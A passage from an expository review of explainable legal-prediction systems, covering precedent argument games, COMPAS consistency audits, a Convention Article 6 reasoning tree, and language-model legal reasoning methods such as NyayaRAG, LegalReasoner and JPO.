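Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent of any output wins the game, provided that the data contain a precedent the proponent can cite and the rules allow some reply to every distinction. A reply may be empty, which amounts to saying that the difference does not matter. Winning is therefore no evidence for the output, and the judge has to look at what the proponent assumed. If a precedent forces the output, the proponent assumed nothing. If the outcome is open, the game lists assumptions that would force the output. If the precedents force the opposite outcome, the game shows that accepting the output means contradicting them, which is a good reason to distrust the classifier.

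### How often the game has anything to argue about

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three public data sets, none from a court. They cover edible and poisonous mushrooms, customers who stayed with or left a telecom company, and applicants to a master's programme. In the table, a case is consistent if no other case forces the opposite of its actual outcome. A win is trivial if the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the new case, so the opponent has nothing to distinguish.

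| | Mushrooms | Telecom customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Cases with a trivial win | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Best precedents per case, on average | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same, with a stricter definition | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The exchange about bribery and deception is therefore not typical of large data sets. In more than nine cases out of ten, the explanation is only a citation that nobody can distinguish, and the program could often have cited dozens of other precedents instead. The stricter definition in the last row comes from *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), where van Woerkom and colleagues choose the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones with the most identical features. They call this definition somewhat ad hoc, and nobody has shown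 that a lawyer would choose the same cases.

Inconsistent data cause a worse problem. For slightly more than half of the telecom customers, some precedent forces the opposite of what the customer did, so the program could be used to defend a wrong prediction about them just as easily as a right one. When Prakken and Ratsma connected the method to a trained classifier, it found trivial wins for 97 per cent of the correct predictions about these customers and 94 per cent of the incorrect ones, so an apparently unanswerable precedent was almost no evidence that a prediction was right. The gap was much wider on the admissions data, where the method found trivial wins for 95 per cent of the correct predictions and 69 per cent of the incorrect ones.

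A program could at least warn its user when the precedents conflict, which would be useful because the telecom classifier scored an F1 of 0.89 on consistent cases and only 0.72 on inconsistent ones. Prakken and Ratsma also suggest showing precedents with the opposite outcome, even when the game does not require it. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022), in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, consider it undesirable to discard cases until the rest are consistent, so they rank precedents by authoritativeness and try four ways of measuring it.

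### What the COMPAS data showed

Data on COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool, provided a test closer to the courts. The news outlet ProPublica obtained the tool's scores for defendants assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and separately compiled their criminal histories. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues searched this data for landmark cases, which set a new precedent because no other case already forces their outcome. They found that a relatively small number of landmarks forced the decision in almost all the other cases.

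That theory handles only two outcomes, so it could not test COMPAS's own scores, which run from 1 to 10. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, used a version that can handle these scores. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence has a score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences should score between 5 and 8, because her age and record make her a higher risk than the first defendant, and her age, record and sex make her a lower risk than the second.

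Van Woerkom and colleagues applied this test to 11,671 records, using age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, number of prior offences and whether the person had a partner. Between 0 and 14 per cent of the cases were consistent, depending on the type of score and how they set the directions. They think the most likely cause of the low consistency is missing features rather than erratic software. COMPAS also uses information such as drug problems and education, which ProPublica did not receive. If the 25-year-old scored only 4, she would seem to break the rule, but a much more serious drug problem in the 30-year-old could explain her lower score.

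COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores. When the researchers used the ten-point scores as the features and set the directions by hand, all the recommendations were consistent, meaning that nobody received a lower level than a person whose scores were equal or lower on every scale. Precedents would therefore explain this last step well, but they would be little help to a defendant who wants to know why her risk scores are high.

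The analysis also uncovered an error that, according to van Woerkom and colleagues, seems to have gone unnoticed despite years of scrutiny. COMPAS computes a raw score, then converts it to a ten-point scale by ranking it against a reference group. In ProPublica's data, the raw and ten-point scores do not match consistently, which casts doubt on earlier studies that used them. The theory began as a model of how lawyers argue, but here its comparison of cases helped to audit the data.

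### Choosing the factors and their directions

All these results depend on choices that someone makes before the program cites any precedent. Van Woerkom and colleagues set the directions of the COMPAS features by hand, by correlation and by linear regression, using the same defendants and software each time. For the supervision levels, the first two methods gave the same figures. With regression, consistency fell from 100 to 22 per cent on the ten-point scores, and from 72 to 0 per cent when they used the labels "low", "medium" and "high".

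In court, the parties may dispute the direction of a fact. If the importer in the VAT case had traded with the supplier for ten years, her lawyer would call that a sign of good faith. The tax authority would reply that after ten years she must have known that the supplier had no warehouse. Fixing the direction in the program in advance settles this dispute in favour of one party.

The theory also assumes that a feature affects the outcome in the same direction whatever else is true. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample by Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but the two together may be a reason to go. Prakken and Ratsma concede that this assumption may make their method less suitable for non-linear models. This limit is awkward because neural networks, the models that most need explaining, are non-linear. Some newer versions of the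 theory insert intermediate conclusions between the facts and the outcome. In *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) answer Trevor Bench-Capon's objection that such models ignore how strongly the facts establish an intermediate factor.

Comparing cases by their factors requires identifying the factors first. A classifier such as LEGAL-BERT reads a Strasbourg case as running text, and experts would need a very long time to label thousands of judgments by hand. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (December 2025), Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues tried leaving the precedents unlabelled. For each old case, a language model receives its text and a list of the new case's factors. The model determines whether the list covers the old case and, if so, which of the factors appear there. A conventional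 argumentation program then works out the result from the lists the model produces.

They tested the system on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, and counted an answer as right if it matched the argumentation program's output given perfect labels. The figures therefore measure how well the system follows the method, not whether the lending decisions are sensible. With GPT-4o and six factors in the new case, the system was right in 24 or 46 per cent of cases, depending on which outcome the program assumed by default. A single prompt containing all the cases did better, at 54 and 60 per cent. With all ten factors present, the system reached 98 and 96 per cent, against 18 and 80 per cent for the single prompt.

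Much of this improvement probably comes from the design of the test. The language models tended to treat old cases as relevant when they were not. If the new case contains all ten factors, every old case is relevant, so this mistake cannot happen. With six factors, only about one old case in sixteen is relevant. Real disputes usually contain only some of the possible factors, so the weak results are more informative for courts than the strong ones. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4o, though, and might be better at choosing the relevant cases.

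### Defending an output that rests on something else

Even with perfect factors, Prakken and Ratsma's method does not inspect the classifier. If the classifier based the importer's 82 per cent on the name of the court, the program could still justify it by citing an earlier importer who won with a valid invoice and signed delivery notes. If the developer had removed the court's name from the list of features because it is legally irrelevant, no move in the game could include the court's name.

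Prakken and Ratsma accept that their explanation can differ completely from how the classifier works. Their method shows how a different, more readable model can justify the prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She worries that a separate explanation model, which must be less accurate than the classifier, could lead users away from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their system makes no competing predictions and only reveals the assumptions that would justify the classifier's prediction. They think the only way to settle which approach is better is to build and test both.

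Other researchers tie the precedents more closely to the prediction. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) surveys "twin systems", which estimate how much weight a neural network gives each feature and use these weights to retrieve similar cases. If the VAT predictor relied heavily on the name of the court, cases from the same court would tend to appear first, and an alert judge might notice the pattern. This works only if the estimated weights are accurate. Keane and Kenny found 21 distinct twin systems in 1,102 search results, and they describe user testing as a much-ignored issue.

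A developer can also use the precedents themselves to make the prediction. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend by treating past cases as opposing arguments. The model was right for 66.3 per cent of defendants, against 67.5 per cent for a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The argument model was about 91 per cent smaller on average. Its users read the argument that produced the output, so the problem of a separate defence does not arise. But people can read a decision tree too, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a court would lose by giving up a neural network.

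The precedent game still has one advantage over a highlighted passage because a litigant can argue against it. Prakken and Ratsma stress that their explanations help people understand an output and also give them grounds to criticise it. In the trade-secret dispute, the defendant's lawyer could argue that bribing an employee is unlike deceiving the owner. She could also argue that the precedent a defendant won is the closer match.

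Even if the lawyer refutes both substitutions, the classifier's score will stay the same, and the program can start a new game from another of its best precedents. If the judge has adopted the comparison with the precedent as a reason for the decision, the lawyer has defeated that reason. But if the judge gives weight to the score itself, the refutation does not address it, because the classifier did not use the comparison to calculate the score.

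## Models that decide in legal steps

A lawyer's objection to a finding can change the score only if the program calculates the score from that finding. Some researchers therefore build the legal steps into the prediction. Their programs first answer intermediate questions, such as which statute applies or whether the authorities delayed a trial, and then derive the result from those answers. In some of these designs, people can read every step after the first. In others, the steps have legal names but run inside a neural network.

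### Article, charge and sentence

Two early designs for Chinese criminal cases came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced TopJudge, which takes the facts from a criminal judgment and predicts the relevant articles of the criminal code, the charge, and the length of the sentence, in the order a judge in a civil-law country would decide them. In one example, a defendant stole 8,500 yuan in cash and some clothes from a shop. The facts lead to Article 264, Article 264 leads to a charge of theft, and the article and charge together lead to six months in prison.

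The network turns the facts into a list of numbers and has a separate component for each task. The charge component receives the facts and the internal state of the article component. The sentence component receives the facts and the internal states of the other two. Zhong and colleagues compared this design with a network that performs the same three tasks without these links between components. The table gives the percentage of cases each network got right.

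| Source of the cases | Network | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government database | TopJudge | 94.4 | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| | Without links | 94.3 | 94.1 | 58.7 |
| Peking University database | TopJudge | 95.4 | 95.6 | 57.8 |
| | Without links | 95.0 | 95.0 | 58.4 |
| Supreme People's Court competition | TopJudge | 86.3 | 85.7 | 38.3 |
| | Without links | 84.5 | 83.4 | 39.5 |

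The links slightly improved predictions of the articles and charges, but made predictions of the sentence slightly less accurate in two of the three collections. They helped more with uncommon charges. On the Peking University cases, the F1 score for charges rose from 62 to 71 when rare charges counted as much as common ones. Real caseloads would be harder to predict, because the team had removed cases with several defendants or charges, along with the rarest articles and charges.

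Linked steps also prevent some contradictions. In one case the defendant burned a pile of weeds and set a forest on fire. The network without links predicted a charge of arson and a sentence of one to two years, although arson under the relevant article carries more than ten years. TopJudge correctly predicted a charge of negligently causing a fire and a sentence of at most six months.

The team considers TopJudge interpretable because it works through a case in the same order as a judge. But each step passes only a list of numbers to the next, and the charge component also reads the facts directly. A defence lawyer who proves that Article 264 does not apply can't work out which charge the program would have predicted without it, and the predicted charge may not have depended on the article at all.

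*Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to an explanation a defendant could dispute. Its model, QAjudge, has three networks. The first picks yes-or-no questions from a fixed list, the second answers them from the facts, and the third predicts the judgment from the answers. In a robbery case, the questions might include whether the defendant took property and whether he used violence. Training rewards the model for asking few questions, so a judge has less to check. The team reports accuracy comparable to the best models of the time.

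The answers also let the judge intervene. Wu, Liu and colleagues object in *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability* that most prediction models go straight from the facts to the judgment, which gives the judge no chance to do so. With QAjudge, she could correct the answer about violence and check whether the charge changes. She still could not see how the second network got its answer from the facts, or how the third weighs the answers together.

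### A tree of issues

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), researchers in Liverpool and Manchester, wrote the second half of the process by hand. Their paper, *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, models Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, as an abstract dialectical framework. In legal use, this is a tree of statements with the outcome at the top, the issues below it, and increasingly specific factors below those. Each statement has an acceptance condition, a rule that determines whether the program accepts it based only on the statements directly beneath it. The lowest level consists of questions that a user answers from the case file.

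The Article 6 tree has 35 of these questions. The program accepts the top statement, that the state complied with Article 6, only if it accepts all five issues: the applicant is a victim, the complaint is admissible, the proceedings were fair and public, the court presumed the applicant innocent, and the applicant had the minimum rights of the defence.

Suppose a shopkeeper complains that her fraud trial took nine years. She had a lawyer, an impartial court and every other safeguard, but the court lost her file for four of those years. The answers about time move up the tree as follows.

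| Statement | Acceptance condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The case took a reasonable time | The length was reasonable, and the government caused no unreasonable delay | Rejected, since neither is true |
| The proceedings were fair and public | The program accepts six statements, on reasonable time, impartiality, publicity, a fair balance between the parties, access to a court and legal certainty | Rejected, since the first fails |
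| The state complied with Article 6 | The program accepts all five issues | Rejected, so there is a violation |

The government can dispute either answer at the bottom of the tree, for instance by arguing that the shopkeeper's own lawyers asked for most of the adjournments. Winning that point alone doesn't change the result, because a finding of "no violation" also requires the total length to be reasonable. The government has to win both points to get that finding. Lawyers on both sides can work this out on paper before the hearing.

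For a case without a violation, the program prints nearly 50 statements, most of them about things that nobody disputes. Collenette and colleagues therefore shortened the printout in a second tool, which advises applicants whether their complaint is admissible. When it advises against applying, it shows only the steps from the decisive question to the conclusion. Most of the 14 Strasbourg lawyers who tried this tool agreed that its explanations justified the advice, though one asked for references to the leading cases.

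Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, shortens the account differently. He reports only the lowest statements in the tree that have a factor for each side beneath them, and calls these the issues of the case. His main example is Boeing's dispute with Sierracin, a supplier that kept making cockpit windows for the spare-parts market after Boeing ended their contracts. Boeing had disclosed its designs to outsiders, which favoured Sierracin, but had also bound those outsiders to secrecy. The explanation states this issue, cites another case in which the restrictions outweighed the disclosure, and concludes that Boeing took adequate measures. It treats a second issue, whether Sierracin had notice that the designs were confidential, in the same way. The user sees more only by asking why either issue matters.

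Organising a case by issues also removes irrelevant moves from Prakken and Ratsma's precedent game. In that game, the opponent could distinguish a precedent because it involved deception while the new case involved bribery. Bench-Capon's tree classes both as illegal acts, and nobody disputes that the defendant used improper means, so the difference never comes up.

The tree also needs far fewer precedents. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million cases, and a lawyer can almost always find some factor that distinguishes a precedent. In the trade-secret tree, each statement has at most five others directly beneath it, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations to settle for each statement. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would resolve the whole tree.

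### Accuracy when a person supplies the findings

Collenette and colleagues tested the Article 6 tree on 40 cases and got the court's result in 39. They had already used ten of these cases to test an earlier version, and one of the ten, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, appears again among the 30 that were meant to be new. For comparison, they cite a 2016 machine-learning study by Aletras and co-authors, whose model predicted the court's result correctly in 84 per cent of its Article 6 cases.

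The comparison is unfair to machine learning, because Aletras's program worked from the text, whereas a person read the judgments for the tree and entered the factors by hand. A judgment that finds a violation usually states what the authorities did wrong. Once someone has entered that finding, the tree has almost nothing left to predict. The 39 correct results mostly confirm that the tree combines the court's findings as the court does.

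The program failed only in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, where it missed a violation. The researchers traced the mistake to a single factor, which records that the government caused no unreasonable delay. Whoever transcribed the case had included that factor wrongly, and without it the program would have given the right answer. People can rarely trace a large neural network's wrong prediction to one entry that they can correct.

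A readable model also lets outsiders find mistakes its builders missed. In the published table, the question for that same factor is whether the government *did* cause unreasonable delays, so a user who answered it literally would enter the opposite of what the tree assumes. The condition for a public hearing has a more serious mistake. As printed, a justified closed hearing meets the condition only if the court also did not pronounce its judgment publicly. Article 6 allows a court to exclude the public, for example to protect someone's private life, but requires it to pronounce the judgment publicly. A court that did both would fail the condition, and the tree would report a violation. The test results don't reveal this mistake, but a lawyer can find it in a few minutes by comparing the table with the Convention.

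### Letting a classifier find the factors

Answering 35 questions about every file would use up much of the time a backlogged court hopes to save. A hybrid system uses a classifier to answer the questions and keeps the readable model for the rest. For *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) trained a transformer to read the facts of Article 6 cases and output the issues and factors that justify the result.

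Over four evenings, 27 final-year law students labelled 695 cases for the training data, which took about 216 hours of work in total. A pilot had shown that labelling the questions at the bottom of the tree was too taxing, so the students labelled 18 intermediate factors and the five issues above them. They read the part of each judgment in which the court gives its legal reasoning, so they did not have to judge the facts themselves. Even so, their agreement was only 0.55 for cases with a violation and 0.57 for the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mumford and colleagues consider this substantial for a task with 23 labels, and the average student matched the majority about 95 per cent of the time. But if law students disagree about what a court found even after reading its reasons, their labels are an uncertain standard for a classifier to learn from. The classifier did best on the factors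 that came up most often, so applicants with unusual complaints would be most at risk from its errors.

The SCALE system by Branting and colleagues has a similar design. A learned component first attaches factors to a case, and the factors then explain the outcome. Bench-Capon notes that they had more than 15,000 cases available. With that many cases, a program might also learn the acceptance conditions from data. He suggests this for areas like welfare benefits, where application forms already record many of the relevant facts.

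Newer systems often use a language model for the learned part. In *RLJP* (2025), the model receives the facts of a Chinese criminal case, the statutory provision and a set of written rules for a charge, and decides whether the charge applies. People can read the rules, but the language model applies them itself, so a judge cannot be sure that it followed them. In Collenette and colleagues' design, a conventional program applies the conditions and cannot skip any of them.

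Lawyers' approval of an explanation would not show whether its steps produced the prediction. Three practising advocates rated explanations from *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals and explains them in a structured form, for clarity, linking and usefulness. An explanation could earn full marks on all three even if its steps played no part in the prediction. There is also no common test for comparing stepwise models with models that highlight text. Namazov and colleagues left TopJudge and QAjudge out of their comparison because models designed around one legal task are hard to compare across tasks.

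### What a wrong finding does to the result

A hybrid system for the VAT case might allow the deduction only if it accepts four findings: the importer has a valid invoice, the supplier delivered the goods, the importer used them for its business, and the importer had no reason to suspect fraud. The tax authority's lawyer can see that the result depends on delivery and can challenge that finding with evidence that the supplier had no warehouse. If the judge rejects the finding, the system no longer allows the deduction.

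The classifier that found that the supplier delivered the goods is still opaque. It may have relied on the delivery notes or on the name of the court, and the tree will combine its finding with the others in the correct legal order either way. Mumford and colleagues chose their transformer partly because it might highlight the passages behind each factor. That would bring back the problems of highlighting on a smaller scale, since a judge can check a passage against "the supplier delivered the goods" more easily than against "the court will uphold the claim".

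Errors also accumulate. Suppose the classifier is right about each of the four findings 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all four are right is

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

or about 66 per cent. If the mistakes are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. It is 60 if no two mistakes ever fall in the same case, and 90 if they always fall together, perhaps because the classifier fails on badly written files.

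The outcome can be right even when a finding is wrong, and this makes the accuracy of outcomes a poor guide. Take a tree with 18 factors, like the one the students labelled, in which a single failed factor means a violation. Suppose the classifier is right about each factor 95 per cent of the time, again with independent mistakes. If the state respected all 18 safeguards, the program will report "no violation" only when it gets every factor right:

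$$0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$$

If the state breached exactly one safeguard, the program misses the violation only when it overlooks that breach and raises no false alarm about the other 17:

$$0.05 \times 0.95^{17} \approx 0.02$$

So the program would detect 98 per cent of these violations, but it would also find a violation in 60 per cent of the cases without one. In about six in ten of the violations it detected, at least one of its findings would be wrong. A test on violation cases alone would make the program look excellent, even though a government that read its reasons would often be right to object.

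One remedy is to let later steps check earlier ones. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network* (2019), a successor to TopJudge, uses the predicted charge to test whether the predicted articles make sense. This makes the result harder to trace. Because the charge and the article depend on each other, a lawyer who shows that one is wrong can no longer follow the effect in a single direction.

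### Who decides what is reasonable

A stepwise model is most useful when the questions at the bottom are easier than the case itself. A clerk can tell from the file whether a defendant had an interpreter. But the Article 6 tree also includes the question of whether the proceedings took a reasonable time, which is most of the dispute in the shopkeeper's case. If a classifier answers that question, the hard legal judgment happens inside the classifier, and the tree adds only the easy step from "unreasonable" to "violation". Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives no guidance on how to answer its questions.

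Trade-secret law has the same difficulty. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, judges should consider how extensive a company's security measures are and how hard the information would be to copy. Bench-Capon points out that these are matters of degree, while CATO's factors are either present or absent. Before the program can start, someone has to decide how much security is enough.

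Developers can extend the tree downwards, for example by replacing the question about reasonable time with questions about how long the case lay idle and who asked for the adjournments. Precedents sometimes supply a measure. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, a Delaware court held that a secret was not readily ascertainable because copying it had taken more than 2,000 hours and still had not yielded a fully functional product. Each extension gives the parties something more definite to argue about, but it also adds questions that a classifier can get wrong. Mumford and colleagues warn that a model covering every potentially relevant fact would be unwieldy and brittle. Someone must also still weigh the facts, for example four idle years against the complexity of a fraud trial.

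The objection is much weaker if the judge answers the contested question herself and leaves only the routine ones to the classifier. The software then saves her less work, but she makes the hard judgment and can give reasons for it.

Someone also has to keep the tree up to date. Collenette and colleagues built theirs from the Strasbourg court's guides, with help from an expert on the court. They argue that it is easier to maintain than a trained model because a change in the law affects only one part of it. They contrast it with JURI Says, a machine-learning program that has correctly predicted the outcomes of new Strasbourg cases 59 per cent of the time, whereas similar programs reach 70 to 85 per cent in tests on old cases.

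But their own admissibility tool shows how a readable model can go out of date. The version they described in January 2023 has three questions that refer to a six-month time limit for applying to the court. Protocol No. 15 to the Convention had reduced that limit to four months in February 2022. An applicant who relied on the program could have applied in the fifth month and lost the right to be heard. Correcting the three questions would take a few minutes, but someone would first have to notice that the limit had changed.

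## Language models that write out legal reasons

Collenette and colleagues' tree covers one article of the European Convention, and lawyers would have to write a new tree for each further area of law. Without such preparation, a language model can take a case file from almost any field, write out a rule, apply it to the facts and state a result in the style of a judgment. Its prose contains the same kind of steps as a tree, but no separate program ensures that each step follows from the one before.

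A language model computes each piece of its text from everything before it, including the instructions, the case file and the words it has already written. The reasoning it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer because it comes first. But the model can still draw on the file when it writes the answer, so it may get the result directly from the facts, in which case the reasoning has no effect.

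### Rule, facts and conclusion

The simplest way to get a language model to write out legal reasoning is to ask for it in the prompt. A legal syllogism applies a legal rule to established facts and draws the conclusion. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023), Cong Jiang and Xiaolei Yang told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. They tested it on Chinese criminal cases, without worked examples or further training. GPT-3 predicted the judgments better with this prompt than with a general instruction to think step by step.

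A language model can write in the form of legal reasoning without doing the reasoning. Suppose a statute lets a landlord deduct from the deposit the cost of repairing damage the tenant caused, except for normal wear. A landlord keeps the whole €900 deposit because the parquet is scratched, and a language model drafts three sentences in his favour.

| Step | Generated sentence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
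| Rule | A landlord may keep the deposit if the flat is damaged at the end of the tenancy. | The rule is too broad. The statute covers only damage the tenant caused, excludes normal wear and limits the deduction to the repair cost. |
| Facts | Photographs from the last day show that the tenant damaged the parquet. | A fact is unproved. The photographs show scratches, but not who made them or when. |
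| Conclusion | The landlord may therefore keep the €900. | A counterargument is unanswered. In her first week, the tenant sent an email complaining about scratches on the same floor. |

The conclusion follows from the two sentences above it, so a judge who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong. She has to check the draft against the statute, the photographs and the correspondence to notice the gaps, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save her.

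### Supplying the statutes and precedents

Retrieval is meant to prevent errors like the overbroad rule. A program looks up statutes and earlier cases and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use their actual wording instead of whatever it retained from training. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on appeals to the Supreme Court of India. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted whether the court granted each appeal, at least in part, and explained its prediction. Legal experts then rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness of reasoning. The table gives the results for cases with a single outcome.

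| What the model received | Expert score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment | 5.2 | 62% |
| Summary and statutes | 5.5 | 67% |
| Summary and precedents | 4.6 | 62% |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 5.4 | 65% |
| Facts only | 4.5 | 51% |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 3.9 | 51% |

The experts gave their highest ratings when the model had the statutes, but the gain over the summary alone was only 0.3 points. Nigam and colleagues do not state how many experts took part or how many explanations they rated. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.51 for the best-rated combination and 0.29 for the worst-rated.

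In the top four rows, the model was also explaining a decision already in its input, because the instructions for the summaries asked for the court's ruling. The statutes were those cited in the judgment, so the court had already worked out which law was relevant. The last two rows are closer to an undecided case because the model had no ruling to copy. In those rows, its predictions were about as accurate as a coin toss, and adding the law made the explanations worse.

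In a dispute over family property, one of the printed outputs gives the decision as "Rejected" and then explains why the appeal "is accepted". Another begins with the family's deed and ends with a list of candidates for appointment to a post, which probably came from one of the precedents in the input. Retrieval can introduce facts from other cases along with the right rule.

### Checking each step as the model writes it

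Retrieving the statute would not help with the landlord's photographs, because that error lies in what the draft infers from the evidence. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, therefore check the reasoning while the model is producing it. One copy of a large Llama 3.1 model lists the points in dispute and writes the reasoning in steps. A second copy, the verifier, scores each step on three qualities. "Correctness" means that the step fits the facts and legal logic, and "progressiveness" that it moves the reasoning towards a judgment. "Potential" is the likelihood that reasoning continued from this step will reach the court's decision. To produce training scores for potential, a model completes the reasoning *N* times from step *s*:

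$$\text{Potential}(s) = \frac{\text{completions that reach the court's decision}}{N}$$

If seven out of ten completions agree with the court, the step scores 0.7. The verifier uses the lowest of the three scores, so a step that misstates the evidence still scores low even if it leads to the right result. When the score falls below a threshold, the program classifies the error as one of eight types that the team defined with legal experts, and applies a remedy for that type. If a conclusion lacks factual support, the program links the step to the case materials and revises it. If a step misapplies a legal principle, the program retrieves the relevant law and checks the conditions one by one.

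In the landlord's case, these two remedies should catch the claim about the photographs and the missing exception for normal wear. They are more likely to miss the tenant's email, unless the model has listed the origin of the scratches as a disputed point.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on Hong Kong cases. It agreed with the court on whether to support the plaintiff's claim in 80.3 per cent of them, compared with 72.4 per cent for the same Llama model trained on the judgments alone. The system did less well on the details of the rulings. Its output covered 65 per cent of the individual elements of the courts' judgments, as scored by GPT-4.

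GPT-4 also provided the training scores for correctness and progressiveness, so the verifier may have learned GPT-4's mistakes. It used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts, so that they would contain enough information to support the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts checked that the descriptions did not reveal the result, but the added facts were still chosen using the judgment, which a judge deciding a new case does not have.

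### Training a model to write four parts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same case, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *LegalΔ* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards "information gain", roughly how much the written reasoning raises the model's confidence in its answer. *JPO* (Juris Policy Optimization; Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a fixed sequence of legal steps. On a small model, *JPO* scored higher than *LegalΔ* on articles, charges and sentences.

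JPO covers Chinese criminal cases and works through articles, charge and sentence in the same order as TopJudge, but in prose. A larger "teacher" model was given the court's judgment in about 240,000 cases and wrote sample reasoning for each, so its samples explain a known result. A smaller model was trained to imitate these samples, then trained further with reinforcement learning on about 9,700 cases.

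In one printed example, a man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke his leg. The output has four parts:

1. **Facts.** It lists the place, the people, the cause of the quarrel, the push and the injury.
2. **Articles.** It cites Article 234 of the Criminal Law and matches the push and the fracture to the elements of the offence.
3. **Charge.** It names the charge as intentional injury.
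4. **Sentence.** It gives the legal range as up to three years, starts from about one year, reduces this because the defendant surrendered voluntarily, and arrives at 10 months.

The court had imposed 12 months. The reward for such an output is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{complete}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistent}}$$

Correctness mainly compares the final answer with the court's decision. For articles, and likewise for charges, the program multiplies the share of the model's answers that are right by the share of the court's that the model found. A model that cites the right article along with a wrong one therefore scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. For a predicted sentence *Ŝ* and an actual sentence *S*, the score is

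$$\exp\left(-3\,\frac{|\hat S - S|}{S}\right)$$

which in the example is exp(−3 × 2/12), or about 0.61. Completeness checks that all four parts are present and that none is too short.

Consistency is the average of three scores. The first is a simple statistical model's estimate of how likely the cited articles are, given the words in the facts. The second, taken from a table, is 2 if an article directly governs the charge, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 if there is none. The third measures how typical the sentence is for that charge in the training data.

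None of these formulas uses the content of the reasoning. The program reads the articles, charge and sentence from a separate answer block at the end, so replacing the second part with unrelated text of the same length would not change the reward.

In the drainage case, the printed facts mention no surrender, so unless the paper shortened them, the model invented a mitigating circumstance. Its starting point of about a year matched the court's sentence, but the supposed surrender led it to a sentence two months too short. The reward gives full marks for the article and the charge and deducts something for the two months, but it cannot identify the surrender as the mistake, which a prosecutor could do by checking the file.

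The reward also does not measure whether the outcome depends on the written steps. Kang and colleagues address this with a separate test. Their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The model's article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction 83 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent before reinforcement learning. The team takes this as evidence that the prediction depends on the reasoning. But a classifier that writes no reasons could pass the same test, because the collaborators edited the facts and left the reasoning alone. The result does show that the model became more sensitive to facts that matter in law.

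The training also improved the predictions. With a model of seven billion parameters, the F1 score for charges rose from 0.87 to 0.93 and the average sentence score from 0.42 to 0.55. In cases with several defendants, which the training data excluded, the F1 score for charges was only 0.72.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards do not fully capture why particular facts meet the conditions of a statute, or why a neighbouring charge does not apply. Confusion between neighbouring charges made up 22 per cent of the remaining errors. Such confusion matters when a defendant admits taking the goods but denies using force, because the only dispute is then whether the crime was theft or robbery.

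### What experts and automatic scores prefer

Such rewards cannot measure the quality of the prose, so researchers ask lawyers to read it. For *Vichara*, three advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations of Indian appeals from each of four language models. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity (structure and readability), linking (the connection between the facts and the predicted outcome) and usefulness (practical help to a lawyer who wants to understand the court's reasoning). The table compares their ratings with METEOR, an automatic score for overlap with an expert-written explanation, and with the accuracy of the predictions on the larger of two datasets.

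| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | METEOR (%) | Prediction F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 21.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 20.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 23.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 19.1 | 76.7 |

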